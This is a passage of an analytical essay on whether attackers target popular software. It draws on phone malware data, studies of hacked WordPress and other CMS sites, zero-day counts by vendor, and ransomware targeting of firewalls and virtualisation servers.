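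The date when Android overtook Symbian in sales is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Google’s Android dethrones Nokia’s Symbian as world’s top smart phone operating system* (2011) reported that the research firm Canalys put Android ahead in the last quarter of 2010, with 32.9 million phones to Symbian's 31 million. Two competing firms disagreed, according to Engadget's *Gartner and IDC dispute Android's dominance over Symbian in Q4 2010* (2011). Attackers took seven to nine months to follow if Canalys was right, or four to six if Android passed Symbian in early 2011.

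Attackers seem to have followed phone sales rather than the number of phones in use. About 320 million smartphones were sold in 2010, 72% more than in 2009. Symbian had 46.9% of the 2009 total, according to Fortune's *Apple, Android, RIM gain market share* (2010). Over the two years, people bought about 207 million Symbian phones and at most 108 million Android phones, assuming that every 2009 phone that wasn't a Nokia, an iPhone or a BlackBerry ran Android. To catch up by July 2011, Android would have had to outsell Symbian by about 50 million phones a quarter, but only 33 million Android phones were sold in the last quarter of 2010. Symbian therefore almost certainly still had more phones in use when attackers turned to Android. Perhaps attackers expected Android to overtake Symbian, or perhaps people with new phones installed more programs.

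Moving to Android also took attackers little work. Much phone malware at the time consisted of SMS trojans, which secretly send text messages to expensive numbers at the victim's expense. Kaspersky Lab found that the Android versions did essentially the same thing as older ones written in Java, used the same disguises, and often spread through the same criminal marketing schemes. F-Secure's *Mobile Threat Report Q1 2012* (2012) describes a Symbian trojan with a decryption key similar to one in the Android trojan DroidDream, which suggests that some of the same people worked on both. In the earlier formula for Windows and the Mac, the switching cost S was small, which may be why the move took months instead of years.

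### Two shifts that popularity doesn't explain well

New malware for Symbian had fallen sharply once before. F-Secure counted 188 new threats in 2006 and 19 in 2008, when Symbian still had about 52% of smartphone sales.

Kaspersky Lab's explanation is that attackers moved to J2ME, a version of Java that ran on many ordinary phones as well as smartphones and so reached more people. That would be another case of attackers following the most common platform. But F-Secure counted only two new J2ME threats in 2008, so its figures show that malware mostly disappeared rather than moved. The two companies may have seen different victims, since Kaspersky Lab is Russian and SMS trojans before 2011 mainly targeted people in Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

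Symbian had also become harder to attack. According to Felt, Finifter and colleagues (2011) in *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, programs on newer versions needed a digital signature to use the phone's more dangerous functions, and had to pass a security review to get one. But almost a third of the Symbian malware they studied had passed the review.

The attackers' motives were changing too. Only about 10 of the roughly 415 phone threats that F-Secure counted from 2004 to 2008 were designed to make money, compared with 93 of 178 in 2011. Most early authors probably wrote phone viruses out of curiosity, and a new security barrier or boredom could have stopped them regardless of Symbian's market share.

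The later move from J2ME to Android is also a problem for the popularity argument, but for a different reason. Smartphones did not outsell ordinary phones until 2013, so Android can't have had more than about a quarter of all phone sales in 2011, and Java probably still ran on more phones. Yet by October 2011, 92% of new malicious programs were for Android. Whether attackers moved to the most common platform depends on whether we count smartphones or all phones, and a thief can send premium text messages from either kind. Android phones may have earned attackers more per victim, or been easier to infect because their owners were used to downloading programs.

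### The iPhone and a prediction from 2012

In June 2012 Andrew Sullivan argued on the mailing list of NANOG, a group for network operators, that criminals who want as many victims as possible start with the biggest platform and have no reason to bother with small ones. He was replying to a member who had argued that if popularity drove attacks, infection rates would be proportional to the number of machines. Sullivan expected phones to settle the question. If he was right, malware would target Android and iOS, the iPhone's system, "in about equal proportions", after a delay while attackers gave up their Windows tools. If the security of the target mattered more, this might not happen. Owen (2012) quoted the prediction in a reply and thought that attackers look for the easiest target that has enough users.

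The prediction failed. F-Secure found 827 new phone threats in 2013, of which 804 were for Android, 23 for Symbian and none for the iPhone. F-Secure's *Mobile Threat Report Q1 2014* (2014) lists 275 new threats for Android in that quarter and one each for Symbian and the iPhone. AV-TEST's *Current Risk Scenario* (2016) put Android's share of mobile malware at over 99% by November 2016.

This weakens the popularity argument less than it seems to, because iOS and Android were never equally popular. Android outsold the iPhone by five to one in 2013, so by Sullivan's own reasoning, attackers should have concentrated on Android. An attack on iPhones would have had to be five times as likely to succeed before it became the better choice.

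But popularity can't explain why there was almost no iPhone malware. If attackers had divided their efforts in proportion to sales, about 129 of the 827 threats in 2013 would have been for iPhones. iPhones were also common enough to be worth attacking. Apple sold 281 million of them in 2012 and 2013, more than twice as many as all the Android phones sold by the end of 2010, just before criminals began attacking Android heavily. Even a few thousand victims could be enough. French police said that two men behind Foncy, an Android trojan, had infected over 2,000 phones and made more than €100,000, or around €50 a phone.

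### Why iPhones had so little malware

Apple's control over installation best explains why the iPhone had so little malware. iPhone owners could install programs only from Apple's App Store, and Apple reviewed each one beforehand. Google didn't review programs before listing them in its own store, and most Android phones also accepted programs from elsewhere. Felt and colleagues collected 46 pieces of malware that spread between January 2009 and June 2011: 24 for Symbian, 18 for Android and 4 for the iPhone. None of the four iPhone programs had passed Apple's review. The first malicious program in the App Store, Find and Call, appeared in July 2012. It copied users' address books to a server, which texted advertisements to everyone listed. At the end of that year it was still the only confirmed case, according to Kaspersky Lab's *Mobile Malware Evolution*.

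Some owners "jailbreak" their iPhones, removing Apple's restrictions so that they can install what they like. The one iPhone threat of early 2014 worked only on jailbroken phones. Trend Micro's *Mobile Malware* describes a campaign that targeted both systems but infected only Android phones and jailbroken iPhones. These attackers tried to infect iPhones even though they were less common, but Apple's restrictions protected the phones that had not been jailbroken.

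Android's stores provide a better comparison, since the system and its popularity are the same in each. F-Secure identified 0.1% of the programs it received from Google's store as malicious. For four stores serving mainly mainland China, the figures were 7%, 5%, 3% and 3%. A program from one of these stores was therefore 30 to 70 times as likely to be malicious. The company's samples may not match what people downloaded, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to sampling alone. The low figure for Google's store also suggests that it had become much safer than in 2011, when Kaspersky Lab reported that malware could stay there for weeks or months.

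It probably also helped that the iPhone required users to approve every text message a program tried to send, while Android and Symbian let malware send them secretly. Of the 46 pieces of malware in Felt and colleagues' collection, 24 used premium text messages to make money, and none of those 24 was for the iPhone. Google added a warning about premium numbers in Android 4.2.

Slow updates made that warning less useful, because people with older versions of Android didn't have it. Slow updates also left old flaws open. Kaspersky Lab noted that most exploits in Android malware were for outdated versions, and still worked because users rarely updated their phones. But most attackers in these years persuaded people to install something instead of using exploits. ADTmag's *Android Targeted by 97 Percent of Mobile Threats Last Year* (2014) quotes F-Secure on the relatively low number of vulnerabilities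 in Android, and only 4 of the 46 pieces of malware in Felt and colleagues' survey used exploits to take full control of a phone.

Differences in wealth don't explain why attackers chose Android over the iPhone. iPhones were expensive, so their owners were probably richer than the average Android user, which should have attracted criminals. Regional differences are harder to rule out. Premium numbers work only in particular countries, so an SMS trojan's author cares about which phones are common there, and worldwide market shares may be misleading. The most common Android malware of 2012 mainly targeted Russians. Comparing countries where most people have iPhones with countries where few do would help separate the effect of popularity from that of Apple's control, but F-Secure's figures by country cover only Android.

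According to Kaspersky Lab, a system attracts the most threats when it is the most common and allows software to be installed from any source. The evidence on iPhones supports the second condition much better than the first. There is little reason to think that mass malware would have followed if the iPhone had become the most common smartphone with Apple's restrictions in place.

### Attacks on chosen people

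An attacker who wants a particular person's phone has to attack whatever system it runs. In 2012 The Citizen Lab, a research group, obtained phone versions of FinSpy, spyware from the British firm Gamma International that could record calls, switch on the microphone and track the owner's location. It had versions for Android, iOS, Symbian, BlackBerry and Windows Mobile, although BlackBerry had only 5% of smartphone sales that year and Microsoft's systems 2.5%. Criminals who wanted as many victims as possible would hardly have written five versions, but Gamma's customers had particular targets, who might carry any of these phones. Mass malware for iPhones barely existed when the iPhone version came out, so Apple's restrictions evidently did not deter buyers who cared enough about one victim.

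Bank thieves had a similar reason to attack uncommon phones. Some banks confirmed a payment by texting a code to the customer. Criminals who had infected a customer's computer with the Windows trojan ZeuS needed that code too, so they wrote a companion called ZitMo to intercept it on the customer's phone. They made versions for Symbian, Windows Mobile, BlackBerry and Android, and Kaspersky Lab was surprised at how long the version for Android, the most popular of the four, took to appear. Each victim could yield a whole bank account, so a phone's market share mattered less than whether a victim used that kind of phone. The value of each victim also matters for exploits against business software.

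### Extra risk on the systems other than iOS

Leaving out the iPhone removes the largest difference in ease of attack. We can then ask whether Android had more malware, relative to sales, than the smaller systems (Symbian, BlackBerry, Microsoft's and a few others). Kaspersky Lab added 138 malware families to its collection in 2012, including 129 for Android and 2 for Symbian.

| | New Android threats for each threat to a smaller system | Android phones sold for each phone on a smaller system | First figure ÷ second |
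|---|---|---|---|
| F-Secure, 2012 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 0.8 |
| Kaspersky Lab, 2012 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| F-Secure, 2013 | 35.0 | 13.1 | 2.7 |

A result of 1 would mean threats were proportional to sales. Two of the three results suggest that Android had roughly three times as many threats as expected from its sales, and the other suggests slightly fewer. All three probably underestimate threats per phone in use, because many people still had Symbian phones from earlier years.

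Even a threefold excess would not show that Android's popularity put its users at greater risk. Symbian required programs to be signed before they could use dangerous functions and Android didn't, so some or all of the difference could be because Android was easier to attack. These are also counts of malicious programs, not victims. F-Secure came closer to measuring risk in early 2014, when its software blocked 15 to 20 pieces of malware for every 10,000 Android users in Britain, or at most 0.2% of users in three months. This was the highest rate of any country it listed. F-Secure would have needed the same figure for people still using Symbian phones to show that Android's popularity made the risk greater.

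## Hacked websites and the popularity of their software

Websites allow a more direct test than phones or desktop computers, because researchers can compare the software on hacked sites with the software on ordinary ones.

Many sites run on a content management system, or CMS, a program for building and running a website without writing code. WordPress is by far the most common. Its users add features by installing plugins, which mostly come from other developers. *Plug 'n' Pray* (2026) explains that one plugin turns a WordPress blog into an online shop and another turns it into a drag-and-drop website builder. Joomla, another CMS, calls its add-ons extensions. The CMS runs on top of a web server, a program such as Apache, Nginx or Microsoft's IIS that sends pages to visitors.

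### Comparing hacked sites with a random sample

In *Hacking is not random*, Vasek, Wadleigh and Moore used the case-control study, a method from medicine. Researchers gather a group of people who have a disease (the cases) and a group who don't (the controls), and look for features more common among the cases. The method suits rare events. The study's phishing reports covered roughly 12,700 .com sites out of about 90 million, so a random sample of 210,496 sites would have included only about 30 of the reported sites.

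The researchers compared two sets of hacked sites (the cases) with 210,496 .com domains that they picked at random in January 2013 (the controls). In the first set, attackers had planted phishing pages, mostly between November 2012 and early January 2013. In the second, attackers had altered the sites between October 2011 and December 2012 to send people who searched for medicines to unlicensed pharmacies. The researchers then checked each site's home page for signs of which CMS it used, and which version.

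They compared the groups with odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Among the phishing sites, 2,673 ran WordPress and 8,747 ran no CMS. Among the controls, 13,101 ran WordPress and 190,305 ran no CMS. The odds ratio is

(2,673 ÷ 8,747) ÷ (13,101 ÷ 190,305) ≈ 4.44.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that WordPress made no difference. Because phishing is rare among websites, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the risks, so a WordPress site was about 4.4 times as likely to host phishing as a site without a CMS. The method can't give the actual risk for either kind of site, because the researchers chose how many cases and controls to include.

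### How much popularity mattered

To isolate the effect of popularity, Vasek and her co-authors used logistic regression, which estimates each factor's effect on the odds while holding the others fixed. The other factors included the country, the type of web server and whether the site shared a server with many others. Among sites with a CMS, each doubling of the number of servers running that CMS raised the odds that a site had been hacked for phishing by 9%. They calculated that if popularity had no effect, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. For search redirection, the increase was only 2%, which could easily be chance.

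A second regression compared versions of WordPress. Each doubling of the number of servers running the same version raised the odds of phishing by 20%. The effects multiply with each doubling:

| Times as common | Odds for a CMS | Odds for a WordPress version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| 32 (five doublings) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 (ten doublings) | 2.4 | 6.2 |

On these figures, a CMS with 32 times as many sites as another has about 49 times as many phishing victims. Nearly all of that difference is due to the number of sites, because the risk to each site is only 1.5 times as high.

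This effect is real but fairly weak compared with what the theory allows. In the invented example, where platform A was nine times as common as platform B, A's machines faced between one and about eight times the risk of B's, depending on how much the exploits overlapped. At 9% per doubling, a platform nine times as common has 1.3 times the risk, which is close to the equal risk expected with complete overlap.

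Vasek and colleagues also searched a public database for exploits against 52 content management systems and found 56% more exploits for each doubling in the number of servers running a system. Over five doublings, that is nine times as many exploits but only 1.5 times the odds of phishing. One reason could be that exploits overlap, with many working on the same badly maintained sites. Researchers may also look harder for flaws in popular systems and publish exploits that criminals never use. Popularity explained less than a quarter of the variation in the number of exploits.

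### Systems that don't fit

The individual systems follow the trend loosely. The table compares sites running each system with sites that have no CMS. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

| CMS | Sites among the controls | Odds ratio, phishing | Odds ratio, search redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 13,101 | 4.44 | 17.18 |
| Joomla | 3,384 | 7.11 | 23.96 |
| Drupal | 1,279 | 0.79* | 6.59 |
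| Blogger | 637 | 0.28 | 1.08* |
| Homestead | 607 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| TYPO3 | 481 | 0.14 | 4.23 |
| Zen Cart | 149 | 4.84 | 2.35* |

Joomla sites had 60% higher odds of phishing than WordPress sites, although WordPress had almost four times as many sites. At 9% per doubling, WordPress's odds should have been about 18% higher than Joomla's. Drupal, the next most common after Joomla, had no more phishing than sites without a CMS, although it had much more search redirection. Zen Cart, which runs online shops, was the rarest of the seven and had slightly higher phishing odds than WordPress.

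Vasek and her co-authors concluded that the risk was greatest for systems that were both popular and easy to customise. The low figures for Blogger and Homestead support the link with customisation, because their providers run the software and users can't install whatever they like on the server. Apple's control over installation probably protected iPhones in a similar way.

Popularity doesn't fully explain the results for web servers either. Sites on Apache had 5.4 times the phishing odds of sites on Microsoft's IIS, and sites on Nginx had 2.2 times. For search redirection, the ratios were 14 for Apache and 8.6 for Nginx. Apache was about twice as common as IIS, so higher odds were expected, but the difference is far larger than a doubling in popularity would predict. Nginx was less than a quarter as common as IIS, so its sites should have had lower odds. The same pattern appeared among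 sites with no CMS, so the fact that WordPress runs mostly on Apache doesn't fully explain it.

### Were old versions safer?

In the study, Vasek and her co-authors claimed that attackers hacked outdated software less often than current software. This is surprising because security experts usually recommend updating software to repair known flaws. The researchers argued that the newest version is also the most common, so attackers write their exploits for it. Attackers often try an exploit on any WordPress site they find, whatever its version, but an exploit built for a common version may fail on a rare one.

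The evidence depends on the comparison and the type of attack. Sites running WordPress 3 had about seven times the phishing odds of sites running WordPress 2, but their odds of search redirection were only 7% higher. Sites on the latest version, 3.5.1, had 2.75 times the redirection odds of sites on other versions, but no clear increase in phishing. Among 19 popular plugins whose version could be identified, attackers had hacked sites with the current version more often in 14 cases, though the difference was statistically significant in only five.

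Timing also complicates the result for 3.5.1. WordPress released that version on 24 January 2013, but the lists of hacked sites end on 27 December and 7 January. Owners of the listed sites running 3.5.1 must therefore have updated after attackers first broke in. The high figure may mean that redirection attackers prefer active sites. They want sites that rank well in searches, and the owners of such sites probably update more often than people who have abandoned theirs.

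Even for phishing, the regression can't separate a version's popularity from its age, because popularity was its only factor and older versions are nearly always rarer. Age itself could matter, since new code brings new flaws. In July 2026, WordPress fixed two flaws that together let an attacker take over a site without a password. According to the University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* (2026), the attack worked on default installations of any version released since December 2025. Sites on older versions would not have been vulnerable to it, however common those versions were.

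The researchers' follow-up gives a reason not to rely on old software. In 2014 they tracked about 44,700 WordPress sites that attackers had hacked to spread malware. Of the sites that kept running outdated software, 33.5% were hacked again, compared with 22.6% of those that had been current all along and 17% of those whose owners updated after the first attack. The last rate was probably the lowest because the update often closed the hole that the attacker had used.

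### What else could explain the effect

The regression for systems covered thousands of sites but only 12 systems. All WordPress sites share the same popularity, along with everything else about WordPress, so for estimating the effect of popularity they are closer to one observation than to thousands. The calculation behind the one-in-10,000 figure treats the sites as independent, so it probably makes the 9% look much more certain than it is. With so few systems, adding or removing one might change the estimate considerably. The version regression has the same weakness because it compares only about 15 versions.

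Add-ons are another possible cause. In a separate regression, each additional add-on raised a site's odds of compromise by 11%, compared with 9% for a doubling of a system's popularity. The regression for systems did not include add-ons. If sites on a CMS that is twice as common have one more add-on on average, that alone could account for the 9%.

This would still be an effect of popularity if developers write more add-ons for a system because many people use it. But popularity would then act by giving each site more flaws, and attackers would not have to prefer common systems. Particular add-ons also matter more than their number. WordPress sites with MM Forms Community, a plugin with two published flaws and no active development since 2012, had 26 times the odds of compromise, though the sample was so small that the true figure could be from 5 to more than 600.

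The skill of site operators is harder to measure. Content management systems attract non-experts because they are easy to use, and the most popular system may attract the most. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emptying the Phishtank* notes that many WordPress sites belong to small businesses and hobbyists who can't maintain them properly.

Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017), in *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, came closest to measuring the effect of care. They scanned 442,684 domains at 1,259 companies that host many websites on shared servers, and used signs such as missing patches to estimate how much effort went into security. After adjusting for size, the tenth of companies best at securing web applications had a quarter as many phishing incidents as the worst tenth. At 9% per doubling, a CMS would have to become about 65,000 times as common to change the odds of phishing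 fourfold. The two studies measure different things, but poor maintenance could clearly hide or imitate a popularity effect of this size.

### Counts without a comparison group

More familiar figures come from Sucuri, a company that cleans up hacked websites. In Sucuri's *Hacked Website Report 2018* (2019), WordPress accounted for 90% of infected sites, up from 83% the year before. Its share of the CMS market had stayed at roughly 60%, according to ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019). Dividing infections by market share suggests that WordPress sites ran six times the risk of the rest:

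(90 ÷ 60) ÷ (10 ÷ 40) = 6.

Repeating this for other years shows why the result is unreliable. The 2016 figure comes from Paganini's *Security firm Sucuri analyzed tens of thousands of compromised websites* (2016), and the last two come from WebsiteSetup's *Website Security Statistics 2026* (2026). The table uses an assumed WordPress market share of 60% for every year.

| Year | WordPress share of Sucuri's infected sites | Apparent risk compared with other systems |
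|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 72% | 1.7 |
| 2017 | 83% | 3.3 |
| 2018 | 90% | 6 |
| 2022 | 96.2% | 17 |
| 2023 | 95.5% | 14 |

The change in these ratios between 2016 and 2022 is more likely to reflect a change in Sucuri's customers than a change in risk. If the ratios measured risk, WordPress would have become ten times as dangerous compared with its rivals, though its popularity hardly changed. Joomla fell from 13.1% of the infected sites to 4.3% in a single year, and Sucuri knew of no event that would explain it. The company says the mix of software on the infected sites mainly reflects which clients it has.

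Sucuri counted a hacked site only if its owner noticed the attack, paid for help and chose Sucuri. Owners of sites on Wix or Shopify have less reason to hire Sucuri, because those companies run the software themselves. Large organisations may have staff who can clean up a site. A firm known for repairing WordPress will also attract more WordPress owners, whatever their risk of being hacked. Sucuri counts only infected sites, so it has no equivalent of the random sample.

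Sucuri's figures on old software are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. In 2018, 36.7% of the hacked WordPress sites were out of date, which Sucuri took as evidence that automatic updates were working. But Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues had found that about 35% of all the WordPress, Joomla and Drupal installations in their sample lacked patches. If the two samples were comparable, outdated sites would have been at almost the same risk as current ones. This is only a rough check, because the samples come from different years and populations.

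Counts of attempted attacks are no better as evidence. BetaNews' *WordPress sites are a massive draw for hackers* (2014) reported that the security company Imperva had found 24.1% more attacks on WordPress sites than on sites using all other systems combined, which Imperva attributed to WordPress's popularity. If the figure is an average per site, each WordPress site faced about 24% more attacks than other sites did. If it compares total attacks, WordPress received about 55% of them and, with roughly 60% of the market, its sites would have faced fewer attacks each than the others.

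### WordPress and its plugins in 2025 and 2026

WordPress is still dominant, with 41.1% of all websites and 59.1% of the CMS market on 11 August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market shares of content management systems*. Its core software now has few serious flaws. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counted 11,334 new vulnerabilities in 2025, of which 91% were in plugins and nearly all the rest in themes, which control a site's appearance. Only six were in the core, and none of those was serious.

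An exploit for a WordPress plugin works only on sites that have the plugin, and usually only on certain versions of it. The total number of WordPress sites is therefore a poor measure of how many sites the exploit can reach, and the plugin's popularity should be a better one.

Some attackers choose plugins for their popularity. *Mistrust Plugins You Must* (Pai Sridhar, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers who buy the code of a popular free plugin, add malware to it and wait for sites to install the update automatically. Owners who keep their software current are therefore the first victims.

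Data on paid plugins and themes are evidence against the idea that attackers concentrate on the most common software. Patchstack found three times as many flaws known to have been exploited in paid components as in free ones. Yet paid plugins seem to be less widely used. Pai Sridhar and colleagues found an average of 7.5 million downloads per plugin in the main free collection, compared with 1.4 million at the most popular paid marketplace. Patchstack's explanation is that researchers can't easily get the code of paid components, so flaws stay in them for longer. But Patchstack counted flaws rather than hacked sites, and a flaw in a rare plugin exposes fewer sites.

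Pai Sridhar and her co-authors examined nightly backups of 410,122 WordPress sites over eight years and found malicious plugins on 24,931, or 6.1%, which is close to a risk per site. Most of these plugins were harmless when the owner installed them and became infected later, often by another plugin on the same site. Every site in the data ran WordPress, so the study can't show whether 6.1% is high for a CMS. The owners all used the same backup service and may have been more careful than most.

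The flaws of July 2026 gave attackers a rare chance to attack the WordPress core itself. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports that the company's firewall blocked more than 11 million attempts to exploit them. More than a third came from ten internet addresses, so the total depends heavily on how often a few machines repeated the attack. Wordfence, which also repairs hacked sites, saw no surge in compromises, but the advisory from Toronto reported successful attacks.

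WordPress had forced the fix onto sites wherever it could and had worked with hosting companies to block the attack. This supports the argument for uniform defence made in the dispute over Microsoft. Plugins have no comparable defence. Patchstack found that 46% of vulnerabilities had no fix when they became public, and that attackers typically began using the most heavily exploited ones within about five hours.

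### Has anyone measured the effect again?

No later study appears to have repeated the measurement of popularity by Vasek and her co-authors, so the main estimate of extra risk still rests on data from 2011 to 2013. *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, which shares an author with the original study, tests security effort rather than the share of each CMS. *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins* (2018) treats popularity as a possible factor, but it covers flaws that researchers have disclosed rather than hacked sites.

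Joomla would be a good place to start a new study because its popularity has fallen so much. It had about a quarter as many sites as WordPress in the 2013 sample, but W3Techs gave it only 1.7% of the CMS market in August 2026, about one thirty-fifth of WordPress's share. If the 9% estimate is right and nothing else has changed, Joomla's phishing odds should have fallen from 60% above those of WordPress to about 22% above. But WordPress also introduced automatic updates, while Joomla still had none in 2018, when 87.5% of the hacked Joomla sites that Sucuri cleaned were out of date. A new study would have to allow for this difference in maintenance, which could easily have a larger effect than Joomla's decline.

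## Exploited flaws in widely installed and in valuable software

Breaking into one small website seldom earns an attacker much, so the profit comes from breaking into many. Other products are worth attacking in small numbers because each one opens the way to a whole company. In the formula for the attacker's return, the number of machines and the value of each are multiplied together, so either can make up for a lack of the other. An exploit pays for itself when the number of machines exceeds

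cost of the exploit ÷ (chance of success × value per machine).

If an exploit costs $2,000 and works on 1% of machines, the attacker breaks even after trying it on 200,000 machines worth $1 each or 200 machines worth $1,000 each.

Real differences in value can be larger than that. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026), a study of cases handled by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, cites a survey in which the average ransom demand in 2025 was $1.34 million. Many victims refuse to pay, but even if only one in ten paid a tenth of the demand, an attacker could expect about $13,000 per company attacked. The Foncy trojan would have had to infect about 200 phones to earn that much.

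### Counts by vendor

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has published a patch. Zero-days are hard to get, so they are a fair guide to what attackers value. Google's yearly review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a longer list, the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, of flaws that attackers have used either before or after a patch, so that organisations know which to repair first. The table gives counts from both lists. The training organisation SANS reported the zero-day counts for Microsoft, Google and Apple, and the news digest Briefly reported Cisco's. The catalogue counts come from an automated tally of May 2026, *Vulnerabilities & Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), except for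 Google's, which HEAL Security reported for the end of 2025.

| Vendor | Zero-days in 2025 | Share of the 90 | Flaws in CISA's catalogue | Share of the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 25 | 28% | 370 | 23% |
| Google | 11 | 12% | 67 | 5% |
| Apple | 8 | 9% | 93 | 6% |
| Cisco (networking) | 4 | 4% | 89 | 6% |
| Ivanti (remote access, device management) | several | – | 34 | 2% |
| Fortinet (firewalls) | several | – | 26 | 2% |
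| VMware (server virtualisation) | several | – | 26 | 2% |
| Citrix (remote access) | – | – | 22 | 1% |

Almost half of the zero-days were in Microsoft, Google and Apple products, which Charrier and colleagues attribute to those companies' dominance of consumer products. Another 21 were in security and networking products for organisations. If exploited flaws were proportional to installations, there would have to be 84 of these products installed for every 100 machines running Microsoft software. There are far fewer, since one firewall can serve a whole office. Ivanti, which most computer users have never heard of, has half as many entries in CISA's catalogue as Google.

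These are counts of flaws, and attackers may have used any one flaw against a single victim or many thousands. Vendors also differ in how many products they sell, and Microsoft's total includes server programs that home users don't have. The review probably overstates how much attackers focus on phones, because they sometimes needed three or more flaws to break into one. It probably understates how much they focus on network equipment, where intrusions are harder to detect. CISA's catalogue is also incomplete. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its decoy machines. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reported that only 12 of them were in the catalogue.

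Different attackers also chose different targets. Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days. It linked 18 to companies that sell spyware, at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups and 9 to criminals after money, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Spyware companies concentrated on phones and browsers. Popularity matters to them because an exploit for a common phone will probably work on the phone of whichever person a customer wants to watch, not because they want millions of victims. State espionage groups aimed just over half of the zero-days attributed to them at security products and equipment at the edge of a network.

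Criminals, who most resemble the attacker in the formula, also chose valuable software. In one of the largest campaigns of 2025, extortionists exploited Oracle's E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company, weeks before a patch was available. They then wrote to executives at many organisations, claiming to have stolen their data.

### Why attackers choose firewalls and gateways

A firewall filters the traffic that enters an organisation's network, and a remote-access gateway, often called a VPN, lets employees connect from outside. Both have to be exposed to the internet to work, so an attacker anywhere can reach them without tricking an employee. They also have high privileges on the network behind them, so an attacker who controls one can more easily attack the other systems there.

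Most firewalls and routers can't run the monitoring software that organisations install on ordinary computers, and few people watch these devices closely. SANS, citing the security company CrowdStrike, notes that as this monitoring spread, ransomware groups began to look for devices without it. An intruder who stays hidden longer can also steal more, which makes each device more valuable to attackers.

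Attackers may prefer firewalls and gateways because they are easy to exploit as well as valuable. Charrier and colleagues found that many of the flaws in this equipment were basic mistakes that better programming would have prevented. Such flaws are presumably easier to exploit than those in a modern browser, and browsers' share of zero-days fell to under 10% in 2025 after years of added protection. Counts by vendor can't be used to determine how much of the preference is due to ease and how much to value.

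How ransomware groups broke into companies is better evidence than the zero-day counts, because these groups want money and can use any flaw that works. Attackers exploited a flaw, or probably did, in a third of the cases that Sadayappan and colleagues studied. The researchers list 13 such flaws. Six were in firewalls and remote-access products from Fortinet, SonicWall, Palo Alto and Citrix, and two were in Microsoft's SharePoint, which organisations use to share documents. None was in Windows or in anything made by Apple or Google.

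Attackers also target some very rare products. Organisations use Ivanti's Endpoint Manager Mobile to control their employees' phones. Polasek (2026), in *Ivanti EPMM Hits KEV, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN Authentication Bypass*, reported that the number of these systems visible on the internet had recently fallen from 800 to about 470. Even 800 is about a fifteenth of the number that the Witty worm attacked. Yet VulnCheck (2026) describes campaigns linked to China and Iran that exploited two other flaws in the same product earlier that year. At the invented price of $2,000 and a 1% chance of success, each of the 800 systems would have to be worth $250 to an attacker, which is very little for a system that manages a whole workforce's phones.

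Still, attackers may favor popular products within the category they have chosen to target. Sadayappan and colleagues describe the firewalls and VPNs in their cases as common, and CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* notes that some of the most routinely targeted vendors have large market shares. A fair test would compare Fortinet with smaller firewall makers rather than with Microsoft.

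### Ransomware on virtualisation servers

Whether VMware's ESXi counts as common software depends on what it is compared with. ESXi lets one physical server run many virtual ones, each of which behaves like a separate computer. Almost nobody has it at home, but it dominates its niche in company data centres. An attacker who encrypts the files on one ESXi server can disable every virtual server on it.

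In about 43% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, attackers targeted virtualisation systems, up from 29% in 2024. Sadayappan and colleagues give a figure of almost 20% when discussing how attackers deployed the ransomware. The 43% may include cases in which attackers only explored these systems or moved through them. According to Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), virtualisation systems appeal to ransomware groups partly because the groups now try to destroy a victim's ability to recover. They therefore target backups, the systems that control logins, and the tools that manage virtual servers.

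Whether ESXi counts as rare or common depends on whether it is compared with all machines or only with other virtualisation servers. Suppose a group of companies has a million machines, including 8,000 ESXi servers and 2,000 servers running a rival virtualisation product. In one year, attackers encrypt 80 of the ESXi servers, 10 of the rival servers and 2,000 of the 990,000 other machines.

| Machines compared | ESXi's share of the machines | ESXi's share of those encrypted | Risk on ESXi ÷ risk on the rest |
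|---|---|---|---|
| All machines | 0.8% | 3.8% | 4.9 |
| Virtualisation servers | 80% | 89% | 2 |

The two rows describe the same attacks but compare different groups of machines. Among all machines, a rare platform has nearly five times the risk of the rest, the opposite of what we would expect if attackers favoured common software. Among virtualisation servers, however, the more common product has twice the risk of the less common one, which fits that expectation.

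The second comparison is the right one for the extra-risk test, because a company can choose between ESXi and another virtualisation product but can't replace ESXi with a laptop. The first comparison is about which machines an intruder values most. Filling in the second row with real figures requires knowing how many organisations run each virtualisation product and how many of those organisations attackers hit. Mandiant's 43% is a share of intrusions, so it can't supply those figures.

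Attackers who hit ESXi may not have chosen it as a platform, since they have usually entered the company some other way and attack whatever runs its servers. Sadayappan and colleagues describe ESXi break-ins that mostly relied on passwords or new accounts, and mention only one where the attacker exploited a flaw in ESXi. The ransomware does have to work on the system, but that is becoming less of an obstacle. Mandiant saw twice as many ransomware families that could run on both Windows and Linux in 2025 as in 2024.

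### Attackers who keep their old exploits

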